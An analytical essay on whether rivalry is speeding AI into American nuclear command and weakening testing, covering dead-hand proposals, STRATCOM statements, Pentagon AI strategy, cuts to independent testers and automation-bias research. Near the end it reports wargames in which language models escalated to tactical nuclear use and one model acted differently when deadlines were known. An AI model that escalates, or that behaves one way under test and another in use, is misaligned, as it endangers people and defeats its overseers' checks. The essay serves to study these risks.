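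A state could want an automated threat even if its rival had no AI, so the motive also differs from the usual arms-race motive. A race could still develop if both sides came to believe such threats work. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel gains the advantage, and a second driver who does the same only guarantees a crash. A government that expected its rival to automate might therefore hurry to do it first. There is no public evidence that any government is thinking this way.

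### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known American argument for automated launch is defensive. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They noted that this went well beyond Perimeter because the system would act on its own assessment of the attack.

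The reaction was mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, answered "No. We do not" at a conference (Breaking Defense, 2019).

The most detailed reply, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputed the threat itself. O'Brien argued that over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time, though they would know less about where it would land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. Even if an attack destroyed Washington, American missile submarines would still be at sea. O'Brien would rather spend money on mobile command posts, or on letting the president's aircraft refuel in flight, than on automated launch.

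He also doubted that software could cope with a war in which the enemy feeds it false data and destroys its sensors. AI has improved a great deal since 2019, so his general doubts carry less weight now. The problem of missing or deceptive data remains, and it is worst for the weapons that most worry Lowther and McGiffin, such as stealthy cruise missiles, because faster software doesn't help if radars fail to detect the missile.

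Lowther replied that critics had attacked a straw man. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019), he explained that the original article's title was meant to draw readers in and that AI was only one of four options. This is partly fair, but the original article did propose that AI should decide which response to use. He also predicted that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its current leaders ruled out. This is a clear claim that rivalry speeds adoption, but it comes from an advocate, not from someone planning a programme.

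*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a more careful version. Soon after taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint. Here the defensive argument resembles Schelling's, although the aim is to deter an attack on the United States rather than to win territory.

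The manual mode has merit because presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and thinking through the choices calmly beforehand would probably help, with or without AI. The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms check each assessment and calling in a human if the results differ. That would catch some errors, but algorithms that shared training data or sensors could all make the same mistake, and then the system would not call in a human.

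## AI at United States Strategic Command

Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, says it does not want a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically. General Anthony Cotton, who took charge of it in December 2022, promised that his headquarters would never have a machine like the one that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). But he and his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, have wanted AI for many other tasks. Their public statements are good evidence that the command uses AI to analyse data, but much weaker evidence that it is hurrying AI into nuclear command because of what China or Russia is building.

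### From developing AI to calling it integral

Cotton gave his fullest public account in October 2024, at an annual conference on military intelligence systems. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), he said the command was developing AI tools to support human decisions in complicated situations with little time. He also admitted that the command's data were not ready, because they came in incompatible formats and staff still entered some of them by hand. In *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs*, 404 Media complained of vague buzzwords, which is fair, since Cotton did not describe any tool in detail.

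In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. He added that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which implies that most of those systems did not have it yet.

A year later Correll went further, writing in his annual posture statement to Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the sentence, which is easy to read too much into. The use Correll names in it is interpreting large streams of data. He also credits a Pentagon drive to create an "AI-first" workforce, so he may partly have been reporting what his superiors wanted to hear. Besides running nuclear forces, the command leads on the military use of the radio spectrum and plans conventional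 long-range strikes, and the sentence doesn't specify which of these jobs depend on AI.

Correll said much less about AI in his other statements to the Senate. He did not mention it in his opening remarks at the hearing that month, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). Before his confirmation in 2025, he answered eleven written questions about NC3 in the committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, and neither the questions nor his answers mentioned AI. In August 2026 he spoke about AI at length at a conference, but said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. This record is consistent with analysts at the command using AI every day while few AI tools have reached the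 nuclear systems themselves.

### How close each use comes to a launch decision

Officials have named uses ranging from routine maintenance to advice for the president. The table lists them roughly in order of how directly they could influence a decision to launch.

| Use | Status in public statements | How an error could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Suggested in 2025 | Equipment fails when someone needs it |
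| Sending orders | Suggested in 2025 | A real order arrives late or not at all |
| Cyber defence | Pilot programme by 2025 | Software misses an intruder or cuts a healthy link |
| Intelligence analysis | In use by 2026 | Leaders misjudge a rival before or during a crisis |
| Planning and wargames | Wanted in 2024, proposed again in 2026 | A flawed plan reaches the menu of options |
| Warning | Proposed in 2026 | Leaders expect an attack that isn't coming, or miss one that is |
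| Options for the president | Tools in development in 2024 | The president chooses from bad or badly checked options |

The first two rows come from a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers that TWZ covered in 2025. One of them, Major General Ty Neuman, said that no human operator could work out which of a hundred communication paths an enemy had compromised, so AI should choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order. This is one of the safer ideas, though it sounds alarming because it comes so late in the process. Launch crews check the codes in every order, so bad routing could lose a genuine order but shouldn't be able to produce a false one, which means it mostly threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

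The best evidence of actual work on nuclear systems is in cyber defence. Congress ordered a pilot programme to monitor NC3 networks for intruders, and Cotton wanted the monitoring to include AI. Correll told senators that he needed sensors that could detect when a skilled intruder changes the pattern of traffic on a network. Machine learning suits this task because software can learn what normal traffic looks like from plentiful examples. A false alarm usually leads only to an investigation. It could do more harm in a crisis if the software isolated a link and officers mistook the silence for the start of an attack.

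AI for intelligence analysis is further from the launch order, but it is already in use and harder to isolate. Cotton called for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into the risk that one model's errors might cascade through others. Shanahan has a similar worry about language models.

Correll's remarks about warning are ambiguous. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving leaders earlier notice. RYAN was meant to do the same job, and AI would share its weakness, a lack of past attacks to learn from. Correll's written answers supported adding data from "non-traditional" sensors to help recognise missiles in flight, but did not mention AI. More sensors make it harder for people to combine the readings themselves, so his proposal would probably increase demand for software that can.

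Strategic Command might not be the organisation to announce such software. As the Senate Armed Services Committee noted in its questions, US Space Command is now responsible for the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that combines their data. Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system, and the armed services buy most of the parts.

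The use of AI closest to a launch decision is drafting options for the president. In November 2024 Cotton said that if a president asked him for something, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Faster planning could save a lot of time in a slow crisis or a limited war, when a president might want something that isn't among the prepared plans. He can't have been thinking mainly of a surprise attack, because the missiles would land long before two hours had passed. Some of those two hours presumably go to checking the options, for example whether a missile aimed at North Korea would have to fly over Russia. If software drafts the options in two minutes, commanders will have to decide whether to use the time saved to check them or send them straight to the president.

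### Old equipment and new software

Strategic Command would be getting a lot of new software even if no rival had AI. Many parts of NC3 use analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing with digital equipment (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). Besides the new satellites and airborne command posts, the programme includes new aircraft to relay orders to submarines and upgraded radio stations to transmit to them. The B-52H bomber, which Cotton described as a 65-year-old aircraft with at least 25 more years to serve, is getting a two-way nuclear communications link.

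Cotton found it hard to persuade people that modernization was urgent, because the old equipment still works. In CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he compared it to a car from the 1960s, which needs constant attention from a mechanic, while a modern car can diagnose many of its own faults. This is a good argument for replacing the equipment and for using AI in maintenance, but it does not depend on competition with China.

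Correll told senators in March 2026 that moving to the next generation of nuclear forces would take 15 years and cost about 5% of the defence budget. Five months earlier, the committee had cited a Pentagon projection of 6 to 7% in its written questions to him. Both figures cover missiles, submarines and bombers as well as NC3, so one can infer little from them about the cost of the command system and nothing about AI.

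NC3 is also hard to modernise as a whole. Cotton estimates that about 68% of it belongs to the Air Force, and Hays thinks too many organisations still share responsibility for the rest of the work. One of them could add a sensible AI tool to its own system without anyone studying how the tool affects the others. Chris Adams, a manager at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, compared replacing NC3 to swinging along playground rings, where a child grabs the next ring before letting go of the last, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). This gradual pace offers some protection, because if operators keep the old system running alongside the new one, they can compare the two before they rely on the software.

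The dates suggest that ageing equipment was a reason for modernization before rivalry was. Cotton said that the plans for new missiles, submarines and bombers reflected the world of 2010, and Correll has said that work on NC3 is aligned with those plans. In 2010 China's nuclear build-up had barely begun, and militaries had little interest in deep learning.

Rivalry has since become a reason to hurry. In his written answers, Correll agreed with a congressional commission that wanted the whole nuclear programme to move faster because of Russia and China. He also said the military had to innovate faster than its adversaries. If new digital equipment arrives sooner, the AI that runs on it may too. That would count as racing, even though it would be a response to China's missiles rather than its software.

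Digital equipment also creates part of the need for AI, because it has to be monitored for intruders. Correll told senators that he had deliberately put cyber first in his list of five growing threats. Russian or Chinese hacking could therefore speed up American adoption of AI even if neither country used AI in its own nuclear command system.

### What officials mean by decision advantage

American officials most often justify AI with the phrase "decision advantage". Cotton used it to mean having better information than an adversary and deciding faster. In his Senate testimony, he also said he wanted to expand the president's "decision space", meaning the time and freedom to think.

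These aims are compatible if software finishes the analysis sooner and the president uses the minutes saved to think, but they conflict if the president uses them to act sooner. Acting before the enemy can often wins a conventional battle. In a nuclear crisis, it mainly helps a state that hopes to destroy the other side's weapons on the ground. A state that only wants to be able to retaliate gains more from being sure before it acts. American officials may well mean to give the president more time, but a Russian or Chinese planner who hears that Strategic Command wants to decide faster than its enemies has some reason to suspect that the United States wants to act sooner.

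Strategic Command's public position in 2024 was close to the opposite of the claim that opacity adds risk. Cotton said that technological superiority "creates uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries" and that this strengthens deterrence, although he also wanted them to know that the American command system would always work. These positions are consistent, since a rival that is certain of retaliation and unsure how well its own attack would go has two reasons not to attack. But he gave no evidence that the uncertainty would have only this effect, and during Able Archer the Soviet military responded to uncertainty by preparing aircraft for war.

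Cotton referred to adversaries throughout his October 2024 speech, but to their AI only once. He said they were making progress but that the United States was ahead and "must maintain and expand that lead". He did not mention rivals in the passage on AI in his 2025 testimony. His other main argument for AI was that sensors collect far more data than people can read, which would be true without any competition.

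A report in Air & Space Forces Magazine makes the link to rivalry look stronger than it was. It quoted him as saying that a human must stay in the loop to maximise the adoption of AI and keep an edge over adversaries. In the official text, he makes these points in separate sentences and gives the edge over adversaries as his reason for organising data better.

When Correll spoke at the same conference in August 2026, he gave rivals' AI more prominence than Cotton had. He warned that adversaries could use advanced AI for hacking, disinformation and targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). He also said that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". In Emery-Xu and colleagues'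 model, this combines a belief in high decisiveness with high enmity, the conditions under which states have most reason to trade safety for speed. However, Correll was talking about AI across the armed forces, including logistics, and in the same speech he asked for AI that preserves human judgement and reduces the risk of miscalculation. Reporters also tend to quote the most dramatic lines, so the contrast with the full text of Cotton's speech may be smaller than it looks.

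Neuman was blunter at the 2025 panel, saying that without AI "we're going to lose". His view carries some weight because he was responsible for planning the Air Force's future nuclear programmes, but he did not name a rival system or a date that had changed because of one.

There is also a little evidence that the command will hold back when it thinks rivals might not. In August 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), Cotton said that the United States barred AI from authorising nuclear operations even though China and Russia might not do the same. The command gave up little by this restraint, since nobody there seems to have wanted such a system.

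### Racing or taking a back seat?

Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. In its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), published in September, he wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing" to integrate AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command. Three months earlier, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They thought it was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continued, for example on cyber defence.

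Kimball's claim is hard to test because it covers both conventional and nuclear systems, and the evidence is much stronger for conventional ones. In a July speech, he supported his concerns about nuclear command with three American statements: a 2021 commission's prediction that AI would make it faster to find and hit targets, Cotton's view that AI improves deterrence, and Correll's description of AI as integral. These show that American officials are enthusiastic about AI, but none is about China or Russia, or about fielding a nuclear system earlier because of a rival. Neuman's and Correll's remarks about losing and existential advantage would have been better evidence, though Correll's came after the speech.

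The official documents fit Scharre and Depp's account better. A command that was rushing AI into NC3 would probably have mentioned it in eleven answers about NC3, or when a senator asked about modernisation. Correll talks readily about speed in other areas. At the March hearing he said that a key approval for the new Sentinel missile had moved from 2027 to before the end of 2026. No official has given a similar date for AI in nuclear command. In August 2026 Correll still listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI as separate tasks, according to Salem in *STRATCOM*.

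But Scharre and Depp's distinction between nuclear AI and other military AI is blurry, because Strategic Command also wants AI for planning and intelligence analysis, which they count among the Pentagon's main interests. A tool that the Pentagon adopts quickly for a conventional war may end up informing the officer who briefs the president on a nuclear one. Presidential orders to speed up military AI, such as the June 2026 memorandum described in Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), could therefore affect nuclear decisions even if no nuclear programme speeds up. Kimball is right to worry about this indirect effect, though "racing" overstates what anyone has shown about American nuclear command.

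The evidence on safety standards is thin and mixed. In a 2024 speech about staying ahead of adversaries, Cotton complained about the "lengthy timelines" for getting authority to operate, the approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Pressure to stay ahead could lead to weaker checks, but he did not ask to waive any, and some of the delay may have had little to do with safety. Correll disclosed that the centre overseeing NC3 had been "streamlined" to meet a Pentagon directive on its workforce, and that officials would review the effects within two years. If oversight suffers, the cause will probably be efficiency cuts rather than competition with China.

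Cold War experience gives some reason to expect standards to hold. Hays describes how the United States fitted coded locks to its weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the first caused by a training tape, it also issued guidance on using two independent kinds of sensor. The rules became stricter both times, despite intense competition with the Soviet Union. But it took a frightening failure to prompt each change, so this record is less reassuring for software whose failures nobody has seen yet.

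Secrecy limits how much anyone can conclude from official silence. When the Senate committee asked for an unclassified assessment of NC3's cyber security, Correll replied in general terms that overall confidence in the system was high, that congressional funding had helped bring great progress in two years, and that he would keep cyber security a priority. The March hearing was due to continue behind closed doors. Cotton volunteered that he was developing decision tools, so officials don't seem to treat the existence of AI projects as secret. Their silence about AI in missile warning is therefore weak evidence that there is little of it. They would have much better reasons to hide how well such software performs, which tests it failed and what intelligence about a rival prompted it. By March 2025 Cotton's command had completed three formal statements of what future NC3 systems must be able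 to do, and it expected to finish six more that year. If a rival's AI has changed a deadline or a test, the reason is more likely to appear in documents like those than in a speech.

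## The Pentagon's drive to adopt AI faster, and its testing standards

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, signed an AI strategy for the whole American military that lists testing among the obstacles to remove. Although the strategy never mentions nuclear weapons, it is the strongest present-day evidence for the claim that competition lowers safety standards. Strategic Command has not publicly cited a rival as a reason to test nuclear software less, but the department above it came much closer to doing so with this strategy.

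### Speed, rivals and acceptable risk

Hegseth wrote the strategy as a six-page memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as his department is now called. He called military AI a race, concluded that "speed wins", and told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word that way. Hegseth did not define it, and in a memo about bureaucracy it might also mean agreement between offices. Either way, he was asking his staff to accept more risk in return for speed.

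His orders require the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to have their newest models in use within 30 days of public release. The office must also measure how quickly the leading projects deploy their software and report the results every month. In a section on "blockers," he tells officials to remove obstacles to fast fielding, including test and evaluation, certification, and the authority-to-operate approvals that Cotton complained about in 2024. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not written into law.

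Hegseth gave rivalry as a reason for all this, but he referred to "adversaries", "the enemy" and an "AI arms race" without naming China or Russia, and said that the United States was already ahead. He also wrote that American commercial innovation was fuelling the race. Some of the hurry may therefore come from the release of new models every few months, which the Pentagon would be tempted to use even without a rival.

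The Department of the Air Force (2026) has followed with its own AI strategy, which it cleared for publication in April. The department says that adversaries are investing heavily to erode the American advantage. Its data and AI board will move from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to work "at the speed of war" and produce enough evidence for a quick decision, and the department will challenge any older requirement that is not required by law and does not directly help the people fighting.

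The Navy's strategy of July 2026 repeats Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. It also creates an "AI War Council" to pre-approve wartime changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The council was due by the end of December 2026. Approving changes before a war lets officials consider them calmly, but they would not yet know which software the changes would apply to or how well it worked.

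These documents matter to nuclear command because the Air Force owns about two-thirds of the American system, by Cotton's estimate, and the Navy operates the missile submarines. They also show pressure to loosen tests and give a rival as the reason, both of which the claim about safety standards requires. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, "speed wins" means believing that decisiveness is high, which is when cutting safety is most advantageous.

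No public record shows the Barrier Removal Board waiving a test for a nuclear system, and a general order to remove obstacles may change little in an office that has good reasons to keep them. Some of the changes could improve safety. The Air Force wants testers to keep checking software after it enters service, which could catch faults that a single test beforehand would miss. It also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk of the mission, and by that principle nuclear software should get the most thorough tests.

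### Fewer independent testers

The clearest loss of testing capacity came before the AI strategy. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether the armed services have tested their weapons under realistic conditions. The office reports to both Congress and the secretary, so its staff don't depend on the programmes they judge.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office down to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before that, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts instead. Its figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show a partial recovery:

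| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air, naval and land warfare | 48 | 14 | 19 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

An August 2026 letter from members of the two armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) also cites GAO but gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian positions. By any of these counts, the office initially lost more than 60% of its civilian positions.

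The office also oversees fewer programmes, with 173 on its list in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four by January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented faults. They also feared that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. According to the lawmakers' letter, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026.

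These staff have an interest in saying that their office needs more people, and GAO also found that the cuts had streamlined some processes. But the evidence for other losses doesn't depend on staff opinion. When Hegseth's order ended a support contract, the office lost access to its central store of test data for about two months. It also lost some of its secure workspace, which makes it harder to oversee classified programmes, including the many in nuclear command. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether testing has become worse.

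The uneven recovery helps nuclear command a little. By January 2026 the space and strategic unit, probably the one closest to nuclear systems, had regained nearly two-thirds of its original posts, and the cyber unit nearly all of them. The air, naval and land warfare units had regained only 40%. Someone may have decided that nuclear and cyber programmes were the worst places to save money, but no published document gives that reason.

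The cuts are good evidence that testing capacity fell, but weak evidence that competition was the reason. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gives three reasons for them: cutting bureaucracy, saving more than $300 million a year and getting the best systems to the forces quickly. It doesn't name a rival or mention AI. The lawmakers add that the department has admitted that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was involved. Competition may still make the cuts more harmful, since a smaller office now has to check software that other officials are under orders to field faster.

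Congress has pushed back by requiring the department, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The next budget request still proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed that the office also make sure autonomous weapons and military AI work against enemies who adapt.

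### The rules for nuclear systems

Nuclear weapons have their own much stricter regime, called nuclear surety, which covers their safety, security and control. Under the Pentagon's four surety standards, each weapon system must have positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapon secure. The Air Force must certify equipment against these standards before anyone may use it with a nuclear weapon. For the most critical software, a team independent of the developer also searches the code for any way it could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch.

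American designers have long worked to keep the chance that a warhead will detonate unintentionally below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. No series of tests could confirm odds this low, as with the asteroid target for Perimeter, so engineers rely on physical design instead. For instance, a strong switch stays open until it receives a unique signal, and a weak component nearby is built to fail early in a fire and disable the weapon.

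Machine learning is hard to certify under these standards because an independent team can't trace how a language model reaches its output as it can with ordinary code. Such a model is therefore very unlikely to pass certification for arming or launching a weapon, which is a real barrier to the most dangerous kind of rushed adoption.

The barrier is much lower elsewhere in nuclear command. The surety standards cover weapons, while the AI uses officials discuss most are intelligence analysis, warning and planning. If a program gave a general a false warning that Russia was preparing to attack, it would not break any surety standard, because it has no connection to a weapon. The president might then give a properly authorised order based on bad information.

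Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also does not cover software that only advises people, because such software is not a weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

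Most of these rules are department policy, not law, so Hegseth's board can waive them. His memorandum makes no exception for nuclear rules. A waiver of nuclear surety seems unlikely, since it would alarm Congress and many nuclear officers. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the warheads, also has its own rules, which the board can't waive. But protection against a waiver depends more on officials' judgement than on the text of the strategy.

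In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This protects the human role but sets no standard for the information people receive. For 2026, the Institute for Law & AI lists provisions on a framework for assessing AI models and on waivers of the autonomous-weapons policy.

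The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further. It would turn the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, set criteria for testing and create a record of failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and the House Armed Services Committee included a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" in its own draft. Congress hasn't said whether speed or safeguards should take priority when they conflict.

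### How general pressure could reach nuclear command

Hegseth addressed his memorandum to the commanders of all the combatant commands, including Strategic Command. Each commander had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up and to appoint an official in charge of integrating AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. These measures give a nuclear commander reasons to find more uses for AI, though they don't require it in a warning centre.

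Shared approvals are a less obvious route. The strategy encourages "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authority to operate instead of repeating the checks. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, and much of the checking is about network security, which may not differ between offices. But if the Army approved a language model for summarising reports on a secret network, analysts at Strategic Command could use it under the same approval to summarise intelligence on Russian missile units. This could happen without a nuclear test or a decision to waive one, because nobody would have thought a test was needed.

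Hegseth wants three million military and civilian staff to have commercial AI at every level of classification. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks. According to The Decoder, the department's platform for such tools, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, which would be half of the staff Hegseth wants to reach.

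The AI office can now order the release of any of the department's data to cleared staff with a valid purpose, and an organisation that refuses must explain why within seven days. Better access would help people test AI properly, but it also makes it easier to build tools that combine nuclear and conventional information, with no single office responsible for the result.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best argument that faster AI adoption will affect nuclear command only slowly. It argues that a military gains little from an invention until it has changed its training, doctrine and routines, which takes far longer than releasing a new model. The centre expects the relevant capabilities to remain in flux for "years rather than months". It makes this argument to show that international agreements could keep up with AI, but slow adoption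 would also give testers time.

Hegseth's own complaints support this view, and his need for a board to remove barriers suggests that the military does not absorb AI easily. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) also describes his leading projects as an attempt to force adoption across a department without centralised political control. Nuclear command is probably among the slowest parts of the military to adopt AI because of its age, certification rules and many owners.

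The growth of GenAI.mil counts against the argument that the military absorbs AI slowly, but only for some kinds of use. A chatbot needs no new doctrine or hardware, so a person can start using one in an afternoon, while connecting AI to a warning satellite takes years of engineering. Slow absorption is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI is quickly entering the formal nuclear command system, but it offers little reassurance about an analyst who asks a chatbot to help write an assessment. Shanahan worries about this kind of use, which is also the kind the nuclear rules cover least.

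### The dispute with Anthropic

Commercial models come with the supplier's own rules, and in early 2026 these caused a public fight. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and was supplying its Claude models for classified work. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

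The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. The Air Force takes the same position in its strategy, which favors suppliers whose models are available for any lawful purpose, so that "arbitrary private-sector policy" does not govern its missions. Officials also said they did not intend to use Claude for the purposes Anthropic feared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

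A nuclear scenario came up during the negotiations. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Emil Michael, the under secretary who also oversees the Barrier Removal Board, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to an unnamed defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

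The public record doesn't settle whose account of the conversation is right. The scenario was also a poor test of the disagreement. If Anthropic had agreed to missile defence, as it says, its two restrictions would not have prevented this use. A language model would also have little to do in the half-hour before a missile lands, since the satellites, radars and interceptors run on specialised software. The example does raise a reasonable worry that a commander could discover in an emergency that a supplier's permission is needed, though it would be just as bad to discover then that the model doesn't work.

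Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the two restrictions. It refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally associated with foreign companies, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI soon made its own agreement to run models on classified networks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cites similar limits but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them.

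The episode shows that the Pentagon was willing to punish a supplier severely for insisting on limits, and that a competitor was ready to take its place. Other companies will have noticed both. Whether safety standards fell is less clear, because that depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards work as well as Anthropic's prohibitions would have. The episode is also weak evidence about rivalry between states. Hegseth justified the contract clause partly as removing limits on lawful military uses, in a passage that mostly attacked "utopian idealism" and social ideology in AI.

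Neither restriction was about nuclear command, and a supplier's terms can't replace testing. But while the military's independent testers are losing staff, a supplier's refusal to allow uses it considers unreliable is one of the few outside checks. The dispute gave companies more to lose by refusing.

### What tests would have to catch

A language model can be accurate about facts and still give dangerous advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested for this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

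In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

These results don't show that an AI adviser would talk a president into nuclear war. There were only 21 games, and they shared a design, so any feature of the rules that rewarded escalation would have affected all of them. Payne did not have humans play the same game for comparison. The models also played leaders, whereas Strategic Command wants software that helps the people who decide. All three models are now old, and the military is supposed to be using newer ones by the time an experiment like this can be designed, run and published.

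The most useful result for testers is that deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games with no fixed end, it was fairly restrained and lost. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. A tester who had used only open-ended games would have approved the model as cautious. Nuclear crises are full of deadlines, so a test for nuclear command would have to include them, along with many other conditions that might change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

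Tests also need to cover the person who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How Horowitz and Kahn described the AI system's competence also influenced participants. If these findings hold in the military, a quick introductory course or a commander's enthusiasm for new software could make some staff worse at catching errors. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures with nothing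 at stake, and trained officers might behave differently.

An older experiment gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain important events, while students with a usually reliable aid that failed to point them out noticed only 59%. When the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, students followed them about 65% of the time.

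The students had little training, so the numbers would not carry over to a warning centre. But the results show why a human in the loop can't be counted as an independent check. A person who relies on the software to understand the situation will tend to share its errors, much as a common cause can trigger false alarms in two warning sensors at once.

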